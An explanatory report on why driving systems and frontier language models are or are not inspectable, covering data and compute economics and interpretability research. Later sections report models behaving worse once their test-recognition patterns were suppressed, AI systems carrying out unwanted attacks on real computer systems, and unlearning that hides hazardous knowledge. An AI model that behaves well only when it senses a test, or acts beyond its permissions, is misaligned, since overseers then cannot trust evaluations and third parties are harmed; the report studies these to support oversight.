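The problem will shrink as the old cars wear out, but cars last about 13 years on average, so many will still be on the road well into the 2030s. It could also recur, since Tesla has already shipped one revision of its newer computer and announced another for 2027 (Electrek, 2026). Koopman told Axios that aging computers are a "forever problem" for any privately owned self-driving car. Waymo has less of this problem because it operates its own fleet and can retire cars when their computers become obsolete.

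However, Hardware 3 limits the size of a network, whatever its architecture. A large modular system could also exceed the computer's memory bandwidth. The old cars therefore don't explain why Tesla has no readable stage in its driving path.

### Maps, labels and safety cases

Public prices for replacing the other assets are hard to find, so the evidence is indirect. Nebot and Berrio Perez list continuously updated maps among the burdens that commercial fleets can manage but that make consumer cars impractical. Waymo's World Decoder now produces detailed maps itself, which should make the investment in maps easier to replace. However, the company still prepares maps in advance.

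Labeling operations have become easier to replace as well. Mobileye trains its labeling software on many unlabeled recordings and then adjusts it with a smaller number of human labels. A developer that switched from a monolithic to a hybrid design would still need reliable labels for testing, but it wouldn't have to hire a thousand annotators first.

A safety case is harder to carry over, and how long that takes depends on the size of the fleet. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who is 80% certain that new software is no worse than the old needs about 170 million more miles without a death. At its pace in spring 2026, Waymo would drive that far in about ten months. Aurora's trucks drove 440,000 driverless miles in their first 14 months, so at that pace they would need about 450 years. If component tests raised the assessor's certainty to 99%, the requirement would fall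 to 19 million miles, which would take Waymo about five weeks and Aurora 50 years.

A small driverless fleet therefore can't rebuild its safety record after a major redesign. It has to rely on other evidence that the new system is safe, which gives Aurora a strong reason to keep parts it can test separately. Even Waymo needed such evidence when it merged its modules, because crash data on a new system comes only after its release.

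Regulatory approval could add to the cost of a redesign. Under the UN rules, a company that changed its design would mainly have to update its safety case, but special requirements like those Japan has raised could make switching to an end-to-end system more expensive.

The evidence for lock-in is much stronger for cars and safety records than for networks. Tesla could add a readable stage through a software update if it had the labels to test one and its cars' computers could run it. It couldn't add a lidar channel that way, so it couldn't get the evidence that comes from testing two types of sensors separately. If fitting lidar cost only as much per car as the low estimate for a new computer and cameras, equipping Tesla's three million US cars would cost about $9 billion.

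Even so, Tesla may have reasons other than its old cars for not using lidar. The company designed its Cybercab for driverless service, with no need to reuse old hardware, and the car runs the same software as Tesla's camera-only Model Y robotaxis. Tesla may believe that cameras are enough. But its recordings also come from cameras and would be of limited use for training a network to interpret lidar data, so its past choice of sensors still partly constrains even a new car.

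## Which economic pressures shaped frontier AI models?

Developers of self-driving cars had to decide how much labeling to pay for, but language model developers began with a training method that needs no labels. The model is trained to predict the next word in a text, and the text already contains the correct answer. Existing writing became training data, just as recordings of human drivers did.

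### Text that comes with its own answers

A language model reads part of a passage and gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) For a passage w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, the training error is

L = −Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

Suppose a passage begins "The truck stopped at the red" and continues with "light." If the model gave "light" a probability of 10%, the word adds 2.3 to the error, and if it gave 80%, the word adds 0.22. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total error. A 500-word page provides about 500 training examples without anyone labeling it. Because people write about chemistry, contract law and football, the model has to learn something about each to predict well.

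Kandpal and Raffel (2025) note in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that developers have collected most training text from the public internet at virtually no cost. They estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 models from scratch. They assumed that writers type 30 words a minute, hardly pause to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The text would then cost about 0.2 cents a word, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words. Even at this price, the text for every model they studied would have cost at least ten times as much as the training, and the text for OpenAI's GPT-4 would have cost 300 times as much. The true cost would be higher. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost about $86,000 to write, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce.

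These figures show how heavily this kind of training relied on work other people had already done. They don't measure what developers saved, because a developer that had to pay for its text would have bought much less of it. The text is no longer entirely free, since some publishers have sued and others have sold licenses.

This training does not require a stage that people can read, because the error L depends only on the final probabilities. Between the words and the prediction, the model calculates long lists of numbers in each layer, and training changes them in whatever way reduces L. Ordinary next-word training has no counterpart to λM, the penalty for errors in a car's object list. Developers could add one, but they would have to decide what a list for language should contain.

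### Where developers started paying for data

A model trained only to continue text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore pay people to show it what a good answer looks like. In one method, people compare two answers, A and B, and the developer trains a second model to give each answer a score r so that

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

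If answer A leads by two points, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

People also write training examples. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows a former journalist who worked for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. She and several hundred others spent hours on each task, writing questions users might ask, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made those answers ideal.

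AI developers' newest purchases are training environments, in which a model attempts a task many times and software rewards success. Programming suits this method because a computer can check whether code runs. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write grading criteria, according to 凤凰网.

Some of this money goes to Scale AI. Its early revenue came mostly from a few self-driving developers, such as Waymo, Tesla and Uber, according to *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC. By 2024 its revenue exceeded $1.4 billion, and the research firm SemiAnalysis describes it as having been one of the AI labs' largest data contractors.

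Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) takes these figures from The Information's report on a financial document. About 91% of the revenue came from model developers, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of it to its experts. By October, recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In November, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

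Spending on environments is less certain. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC puts Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year. Neither figure shows how much Anthropic spent in total, because the first was only discussed and the second covers only two kinds of environment.

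Even the higher figure is small next to the cost of computing. Mercor received about $560 million from all its model-developer clients in the first half of 2026. Anthropic alone spent about $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same period, according to figures in *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). A frontier developer that knew which internal stages it wanted to label could probably afford to do so.

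Language model developers instead pay people to judge answers and actions. In self-driving, annotators' labels defined what the entries in the system's object list meant and gave testers correct answers to check the list against. A $400 hour of a lawyer's work improves what a language model writes, but it doesn't define what anything inside the model means.

硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data industry, gives a price of about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500) for a recording of every step of one work task, enough to buy about 37,000 boxes drawn around cars and pedestrians at 4 cents each. Buyers have started training models with and without a dataset to see what it adds, and they blacklist suppliers whose data disappoints. If they measure only capability, a dataset that made a model easier to inspect but no more capable would look like a waste of money.

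Paid experts and automatic checks also make mistakes. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and 硅星人 reports that 59.4% of the 138 problems checked had serious faults. Automatic grading works best in programming, so graders of legal or financial work presumably have at least as much trouble with their answer keys.

### The hardware lottery

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The leading text networks before then had to finish processing each word in a passage before starting the next. During training, a transformer processes all the words at once, mostly by multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processors do this quickly because they perform thousands of multiplications in parallel. Developers could therefore train on much more text with the same chips.

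*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced its title term to describe an idea succeeding because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is just as good or better. Hooker warned that specialized chips make it "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path."

A simple calculation shows how a better idea can lose. Suppose a new design needs a fraction c of the usual arithmetic to reach the same quality, but runs on existing chips at only a fraction s of the usual speed. Its relative cost is

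c / s.

With c = 0.5 and s = 0.25, the new design needs half the arithmetic but costs twice as much. Different chips or better software might reverse the result, but someone would have to pay for them while the design still looked worse.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to language models, warning that chips optimized for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage roughly and then refines it in several steps. The example is imperfect because many text diffusion models use a transformer internally and so benefit from the same chips.

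The hardware lottery would explain why frontier models are opaque only if the designs that lost had been easier to read, and Hooker's argument doesn't depend on that. The lottery may be why transformers beat the older networks that processed one word at a time, but those networks had unlabeled internal numbers too.

Developers can influence hardware as well. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which would also create demand for those chips. The largest developers can influence chip design directly. According to Futurum Group's *Is Anthropic’s $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain*, Anthropic's experience of training Claude already shapes the design of Amazon's next Trainium chips, and the two companies' engineers talk almost daily. Anthropic could use that influence, which a university group with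 an unusual idea lacks, to get chips for a new architecture. But advice based on training today's models will mostly produce chips that suit those models.

### What $895 billion commits a developer to

By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to the securities filing covered in Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year. About $70 billion of the commitments is due within 12 months, and about half of the total is due by the end of 2030. 吕 adds that $213.8 billion comes with termination rights or conditions, such as a partner obtaining financing, so the company may never have to pay all of it.

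Anthropic has a financial reason to sign long computing contracts. It says computing bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more," and it attributes most of its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter to such purchases.

Much of the money in these contracts pays for things that any architecture could use, not only transformers. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of the power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases. A power station can supply a data center whatever runs on its chips, so these longest commitments tie Anthropic only to capacity.

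Anthropic's chips suit some model designs better than others. The company planned to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and later signed for several gigawatts of newer ones from 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). It also uses Amazon's Trainium and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. All of these chips are fast at multiplying large grids of numbers, so they would suit many networks besides transformers, but they would be a poor choice for a design that needed long chains of small, unpredictable steps. However, Anthropic rents most of its chips and can replace them when the leases end, whereas Tesla has to deal with millions of old computers in its customers' cars.

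Software adds another cost to switching architectures. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a system that distributes Anthropic's work among the four kinds of chip and took "years of significant investment" to build. The system makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. But if Anthropic adopted a very different architecture, its engineers might have to make it run well on four kinds of chip instead of one.

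Despite these costs, changing to a more efficient design can bring a large reward. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. A new design that produced the same results with 10% less computing would be worth nearly $1 billion a quarter, because Anthropic could buy less computing at short notice or serve more customers. By the same calculation, an inspectable design that needed 10% more computing would cost nearly $1 billion more a quarter. Large computing bills therefore give developers a reason to change architectures, but also make it expensive to choose a less efficient one for the sake of inspection.

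### Mixture-of-experts models

Developers have already made one large change to save computing. In a standard transformer, every word passes through all of the network's numbers, or parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each word and sends the word to the few with the highest scores. If x is the list of numbers that represents the word, the output is

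y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ is an expert, gᵢ is the weight the router gives it, and the sum covers only the chosen experts.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each word, or about 5.5%. A standard transformer of the same total size would need about 18 times as much arithmetic. The real saving is smaller, because a standard model could probably match DeepSeek-V3's quality with fewer than 671 billion parameters.

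This design doesn't fit the hardware perfectly. The chips have to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory and send each word's numbers to whichever chip holds the chosen expert. If the router sends too many words to a few experts, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. Engineers had to write software to handle these problems, but developers thought the savings were worth it. Alibaba, Moonshot, Meta and OpenAI have also released models of this type.

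The spread of mixture-of-experts models is good evidence against complete lock-in, but weaker evidence that developers could leave transformers altogether. These models keep most of the transformer, so their developers can reuse the same chips, training text and much of the software. Alibaba went further in 2025 with Qwen3-Next, which replaces the standard method of comparing words in three-quarters of its layers, but it still learns by predicting the next word and runs on graphics processors.

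The division of work among experts is also less orderly than the name "expert" suggests. The router learns it during training, and nothing requires one expert to handle chemistry and another law. Developers divided the network to save money, so they didn't need divisions that people would recognize. The result resembles the Bosch driving system, in which the interfaces between named blocks adapt during training.

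### Was there a readable design to choose?

Frontier models may be opaque simply because no inspectable design worked as well, regardless of who funded the work. Language software once ran in readable stages. A typical system identified each word's part of speech, worked out the sentence's grammar, and passed the result to a program that translated the sentence or answered a question. Linguists labeled texts by hand so that engineers could train and test these stages. Networks trained on large amounts of text did better at most of the tasks, and developers stopped using the stages.

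This explanation fits the dates better than one based on today's contracts. Researchers adopted transformers and next-word prediction years before anyone signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing. Kandpal and Raffel cite estimates that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra each cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The 2026 commitments may help keep the design in place, but they can't have caused the original choice.

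Public money has also produced the same kind of model. Researchers trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022, and Swiss universities released Apertus in 2025. Neither project had investors expecting a return, but both built transformers with the usual unlabeled numerical parameters.

Still, these researchers used the chips, software and published methods that industry had developed around transformers, so the hardware lottery would also explain their choice. Testing whether readable designs are inherently worse would require giving one comparable computing power and years of engineering. Investors had little reason to pay for that experiment while larger transformers kept improving. Kandpal and Raffel count this reliable improvement among the main reasons for the surge in investment. Developers probably abandoned readable stages for performance reasons, but economics helps explain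 why so few have tried to build new ones at scale.

### Where the comparison with driving fails

A person who reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it does a job similar to that of a driver supervising a Tesla. Because users catch some of the mistakes, developers could sell their models long before they could show that the models were safe to use unsupervised. Users provide less protection when a model acts on its own, sending messages or changing files that nobody checks first.

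The parallel is much weaker for the contents of a readable stage. Drivers, engineers and regulators agree on what the color of a signal or the speed of a vehicle means. If someone asks a language model whether a contract is enforceable, the equivalent of an object list might include the relevant laws, the disputed facts and the weight of earlier cases, and lawyers would disagree about all of them. A question about a poem would need a completely different list.

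Driving is also a bounded task. Waymo can open one city at a time and choose which roads its cars use. A general-purpose model may receive any text, including text from people trying to make it misbehave. A developer can restrict a model to a narrow job, such as finding errors in one company's software, which makes it more comparable to driving. But much of the commercial value of these models comes from their use across many tasks.

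Failures are harder to count, too. Suppose a model gives n independent answers, nobody notices a serious failure, and people would notice only a share d of such failures. By Kalra and Paddock's reasoning, one can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

3 / (n × d).

For a billion answers, the limit on the failure rate is 3 in a billion if people notice every failure, but 3 in 10 million if they notice 1%. If nobody knows what share of failures people notice, the billion answers don't provide a limit. People rarely overlook a serious car crash, but a mistaken medical explanation or a subtle flaw in a program can go unnoticed for years. There also isn't a good equivalent of a mile, since one answer may be a single word and another a day's worth of programming.

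## What can interpretability verify in frontier models?

An engineer at Waymo can look up when a pedestrian entered the object list, but a language model has no such list. Researchers in interpretability, which explains a model's behavior by what happens inside it, are trying to provide something similar. Most study trained models and search their internal numbers for parts with a recognizable meaning. Others change the training to make the model easier to interpret, which can require a lot of computing.

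### Extracting features from a finished model

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, units that each calculate one number for every word the model processes. Anthropic (2023) argued against trying to understand a model by finding out what each neuron responds to, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

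A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to pull these concepts apart. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and record h, the list of numbers in one layer, for each word. The autoencoder turns h into a much longer list f and then tries to rebuild h from it:

f = max(0, Wh + b)
ĥ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many entries of f at once. The autoencoder therefore does best if each entry, called a feature, captures something that recurs in the text. A typical f has millions of entries (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*), but only a few are above zero for any one word.

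Researchers then collect the passages in which a feature is strongest and describe what they have in common, often with another language model's help. They might name a feature "road signals" if it is strong on "stop sign" and "pedestrian crossing." Nobody defined these features in advance, so researchers have no labels to check the names against, as they would with an annotated driving dataset. Autoencoders can extract plausible features from networks with random weights, so a neat description is weak evidence that the model learned the concept. The reconstruction ĥ is also imperfect, and the features don't explain what it leaves out.

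### Tracing a circuit

A list of features shows what information is present, but not how the model used it. Circuit tracing adds the connections between features. It usually relies on transcoders, a variant of the autoencoder. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so its features can stand in for the layer's calculation.

nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, uses three kinds of transcoder to replace the parts of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. One replaces the neurons. The other two replace attention, the mechanism that moves information between words: one covers which earlier words the model draws on, and the other covers what it copies from them.

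Take the passage "The truck stopped at the red" and the prediction "light." Tracing the prediction goes roughly like this:

1. Run the passage and record which features are active.
2. Hold the attention patterns fixed, so that one feature's effect on a later one becomes a simple multiplication.
3. Calculate each effect as aᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ), where aᵢ is the strength of the earlier feature, dᵢ is what it adds to the model's running calculation, and eⱼ is what the later feature responds to.
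4. Work backward from "light" and keep the strongest links.
5. Return to the original model, suppress a feature from the diagram, and see whether the prediction changes as expected.

If "road signals" has a strength of 3 and the product dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5, the feature contributes 1.5 to a later "traffic light" feature. The last step, suppressing a feature, tests cause. If suppressing "road signals" leaves the probability of "light" at 80%, either the feature played no part in producing that answer or the model can also produce it another way.

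The result explains one prediction in one passage. Gao and colleagues say a 2025 version of the method has traced a variety of behaviors in production models, but note that it needs a fresh analysis for every prompt and doesn't fully explain why attention selects particular words. Circuits from another autoencoder method had thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of links, far too many for a person to check.

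### Were neurons readable all along?

Several researchers argued in 2026 that much of this untangling is unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's own neurons describe its calculations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons.

In October, Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its best-known evidence. InceptionV1, the image model behind the early examples, had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture and says weak tools made the problem look worse. With later architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

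Developers made those improvements to help deep networks learn better, and the networks became easier to read as a side effect. If the same is true of language models, commercial pressure for performance doesn't always make networks harder to inspect. But Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and image models are very different from chatbots.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, tests the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts language model with about 35 billion parameters. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (about 7.8%) and set the rest to zero, in every layer and for every word. They left one expert that is always on unchanged. The model's prediction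 error rose by 2.9%.

Setting neurons to zero is a causal test because it changes the model and measures the effect. The test shows that the weakly active neurons contribute little on average, but not whether the written descriptions of the remaining neurons are correct. Tigges and colleagues therefore tested separately whether their descriptions predict when a neuron will be active.

A 2.9% increase in average error is small for most purposes, but it can hide rare behavior that matters for safety. Suppose the model's usual error is 2.0 per word, so a 2.9% increase is 0.058. If the discarded neurons produce a harmful behavior that affects one word in a million, and removing them adds 10 to the error on that word, the average error rises by only 0.00001. That is 5,800 times smaller than the increase the researchers accepted. An average can also hide a neuron's rare uses. Tigges and colleagues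 describe a neuron that usually represents Colorado but occasionally represents tornadoes.

inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons the model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed for each word rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more. Larger models are therefore cleaner in proportion, while the amount to read keeps growing. Whether any of this holds for the leading closed models is unknown, as testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, observes, because their architectures aren't public.

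Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written through Anthropic's fellowship program. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, so its effect is the same even though the inputs look unrelated.

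They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They checked their explanations by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. Their work supports part of Cammarata's case, but models are still complicated. Researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so an engineer looking for where a model stores a dangerous fact would still have to find a group of neurons. If the 1% figure applied to the 320 strongest neurons in each layer of Qwen, about three per layer would still mix concepts on every word.

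The neuron results matter because an engineer who can read neurons directly avoids the cost of training an autoencoder and doesn't have to worry about what it failed to reconstruct.

### Training a model with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models that would be readable from the start. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to everything in the layers next to it. The team instead trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

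The models were tested on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close text that opened with a double one. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it with every other part frozen at its average value. The target was an error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall error.

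The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention component later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The model still does the task when everything outside the circuit is frozen, and does it badly when only the circuit is removed. The circuit is therefore sufficient and necessary for this task, which is stronger causal evidence than exists for most explanations of finished models.

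The researchers found a fault by studying a second circuit. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. An engineer who only ran tests might also have found the failure, but would have had no particular reason to try long lists.

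*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in a dense 70-million-parameter model used for comparison. But all these models are tiny. Gao and colleagues haven't found a way to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and even in their small models, the more complicated circuits included parts that served several functions.

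### What would equal capability cost?

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model costs $40 million to train, in line with the estimates for GPT-4, an equally capable sparse one would cost

$40 million × 100 = $4 billion

at the low end and $40 billion at the high end. A leading developer could find $4 billion, but it would also have to run the model. A hundred times Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 would be about $990 billion, more than all of the company's spending commitments for the years ahead. The multiplier comes from very small models and may not hold for large ones, but it would have to fall enormously before a company could sell such a product.

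There is some evidence that the trade-off between capability and interpretability improves as sparse models get larger. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider without adding nonzero weights, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. This doesn't show that the 100- to 1,000-fold gap narrows, because today's chips do as much work to multiply by zero as by any other number, so a wider model takes more compute to train.

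The hardware lottery explains part of the gap. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on the dense grids it was designed for, but only about 60 trillion on its more flexible units, which can skip zeros. Based on those speeds alone, skipping zeros should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%. They expect better software to help, but argue that even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place, and could never match a dense chip's efficiency. A richer funder could therefore lower the cost of sparse models without making them competitive.

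The researchers therefore don't propose replacing frontier models with sparse transformers. One alternative is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal numbers. When the researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. They suggest training such pairs on one narrow subject, such as deception, where a partial explanation could support a safety case at a manageable cost.

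### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has made a much larger model with a readable stage, called Steerling-8B. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* says it has 8.4 billion parameters. Just before the model chooses its next words, its internal numbers pass through a layer of concepts, many of which have names people can understand. Guide Labs trains it to agree with labeled concepts as well as to predict well, much as developers use L + λM to keep a car's object list readable. The company says a user can trace any word the model writes to concepts, the input and the training data.

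In June 2026, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform built on an instruction-following version of Steerling-8B. The platform is a research preview, open by invitation.

The concept layer seems to reduce training efficiency far less than weight sparsity does. Guide Labs says that it trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and that the model performs in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much text. A clean measure would require training the same model without the layer, but this comparison suggests that the layer doesn't make training anywhere near a hundred times less efficient at this size. However, at 8.4 billion parameters, the model is still small next to a frontier model.

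The low price may reflect how little of the model the layer makes readable. A commenter in the forum discussion *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labeled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The design answers part of this objection, because the output is calculated from the concept layer, and Guide Labs reports that concepts account for more than 84% of the contribution to each word. The other 16% or so comes from numbers that don't correspond to a concept, similar to the embeddings passed along with Waymo's object list.

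A more serious limit is that the layer sits at the end of the model. If the model recommends a medicine and the active concepts are "dosage" and "children," a doctor can see what the sentence was about. But the earlier layers are still an ordinary, unreadable network, so she can't see whether the child's kidney disease affected the recommendation. A concept could also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. An auditor could test for this by suppressing "children" and checking that the dose changes as expected, but would have to repeat such tests for each concept that matters.

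### Who pays for interpretability?

Frontier labs pay for much of the research described here. OpenAI employed everyone who worked on the sparse transformers, Anthropic supported the neuron studies by Shone and Dunlap, and Google DeepMind has its own interpretability team. The labs also have full access to the most capable models, and no grant can buy that access.

Specialist companies have less money. Classmethod reports that Guide Labs raised $9 million in seed funding, which Anthropic would spend on computing and infrastructure in about two hours at its third-quarter rate. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if customers believe that networks are readable. However, anyone can repeat its tests on open models, as inneratom-ai did. The US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to a project led by Northeastern University that lets academics run experiments inside large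 open models.

The labs' interpretability teams have also changed what they work on. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it can measure progress. Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists the team's priorities as detecting misbehavior that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of incidents, with a preference for work that could improve safety within 18 months.

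Lindsey says the reason for this is that Claude and other systems have recently carried out unwanted actions, including attacks on real computer systems, and someone has to work out why. Companies may also be dropping research that doesn't make money. The public statements aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether both are. In either case, full explanations of frontier models now depend more on researchers who have less money and no access to the models' internals.

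### Release decisions

Anthropic used evidence from inside the model when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. Its researchers looked for internal patterns that appeared when the model treated a conversation as a test. When they suppressed those patterns, the model behaved worse in some of the tests. This matters because good behavior that depends on recognizing a test may not last after release. Anthropic described the experiments in the model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests.

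Safety frameworks also contain commitments that can be checked without looking inside the model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build an internal method for getting around the company's safeguards that works at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. Anthropic declared the goal met in October after comparing how well the method and the outsiders got past its safeguards against biological weapons.

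The main laws leave the choice of evidence to developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments, but it doesn't prescribe interpretability. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, using methods that reflect the state of the art. If interpretability becomes normal practice, that wording could cover it without a change in the law.

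### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Interpretability can already reveal some faults that ordinary tests miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and inspecting the neurons helped to show how. Testing only the models' answers would suggest that the training had worked, because the models score worse on questions about the subject.

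Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find deliberately planted behaviors. Their results were more modest for detecting harmful text, where neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A developer that wants the best detector may therefore still have to pay for labels.

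Each of these successes involved finding something. If an investigator switches off a suspect neuron and the unwanted behavior stops, she has good evidence that the neuron contributed to it, whatever the rest of the network contains. But to show that a model has no serious fault, she needs to know how much her search would have missed.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behavior, and that an internal check catches 90% of the behaviors that researchers have planted for practice. Ignoring false alarms, a clean result lowers the assessor's estimate to

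0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

But behaviors that arise by accident in training may look nothing like planted ones. If the check catches only 30% of these accidental behaviors, the same clean result leaves the estimate at about 7%. The developer can measure the 90% but has no direct way to measure the 30%, because that would require a set of real hidden behaviors already found by other means.

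A complete explanation of the model would avoid this problem, but nobody is close to having one. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each circuit they explained by hand, in models that do little more than continue simple Python code. At that rate, 10,000 equally simple behaviors would take one person about 40 years. AI agents can now do much of this work, so the number of circuits is less of an obstacle, but they would still need a way to tell when they had covered every behavior.

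## Will models keep reasoning in text that people can read?

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working toward an answer. It might show a doctor whether a child's kidney disease affected a recommended dose, which Steerling-8B's concept layer can't do. Suppose a medicine's usual dose is 15 mg per kilogram, the child weighs 18 kilograms, and her kidney disease requires halving the dose. The trace might read "18 × 15 = 270. Kidney disease, so halve it: 135 mg." The doctor can check each step, as an engineer checks an object list. For most language models, the trace is the closest thing to a readable intermediate output.

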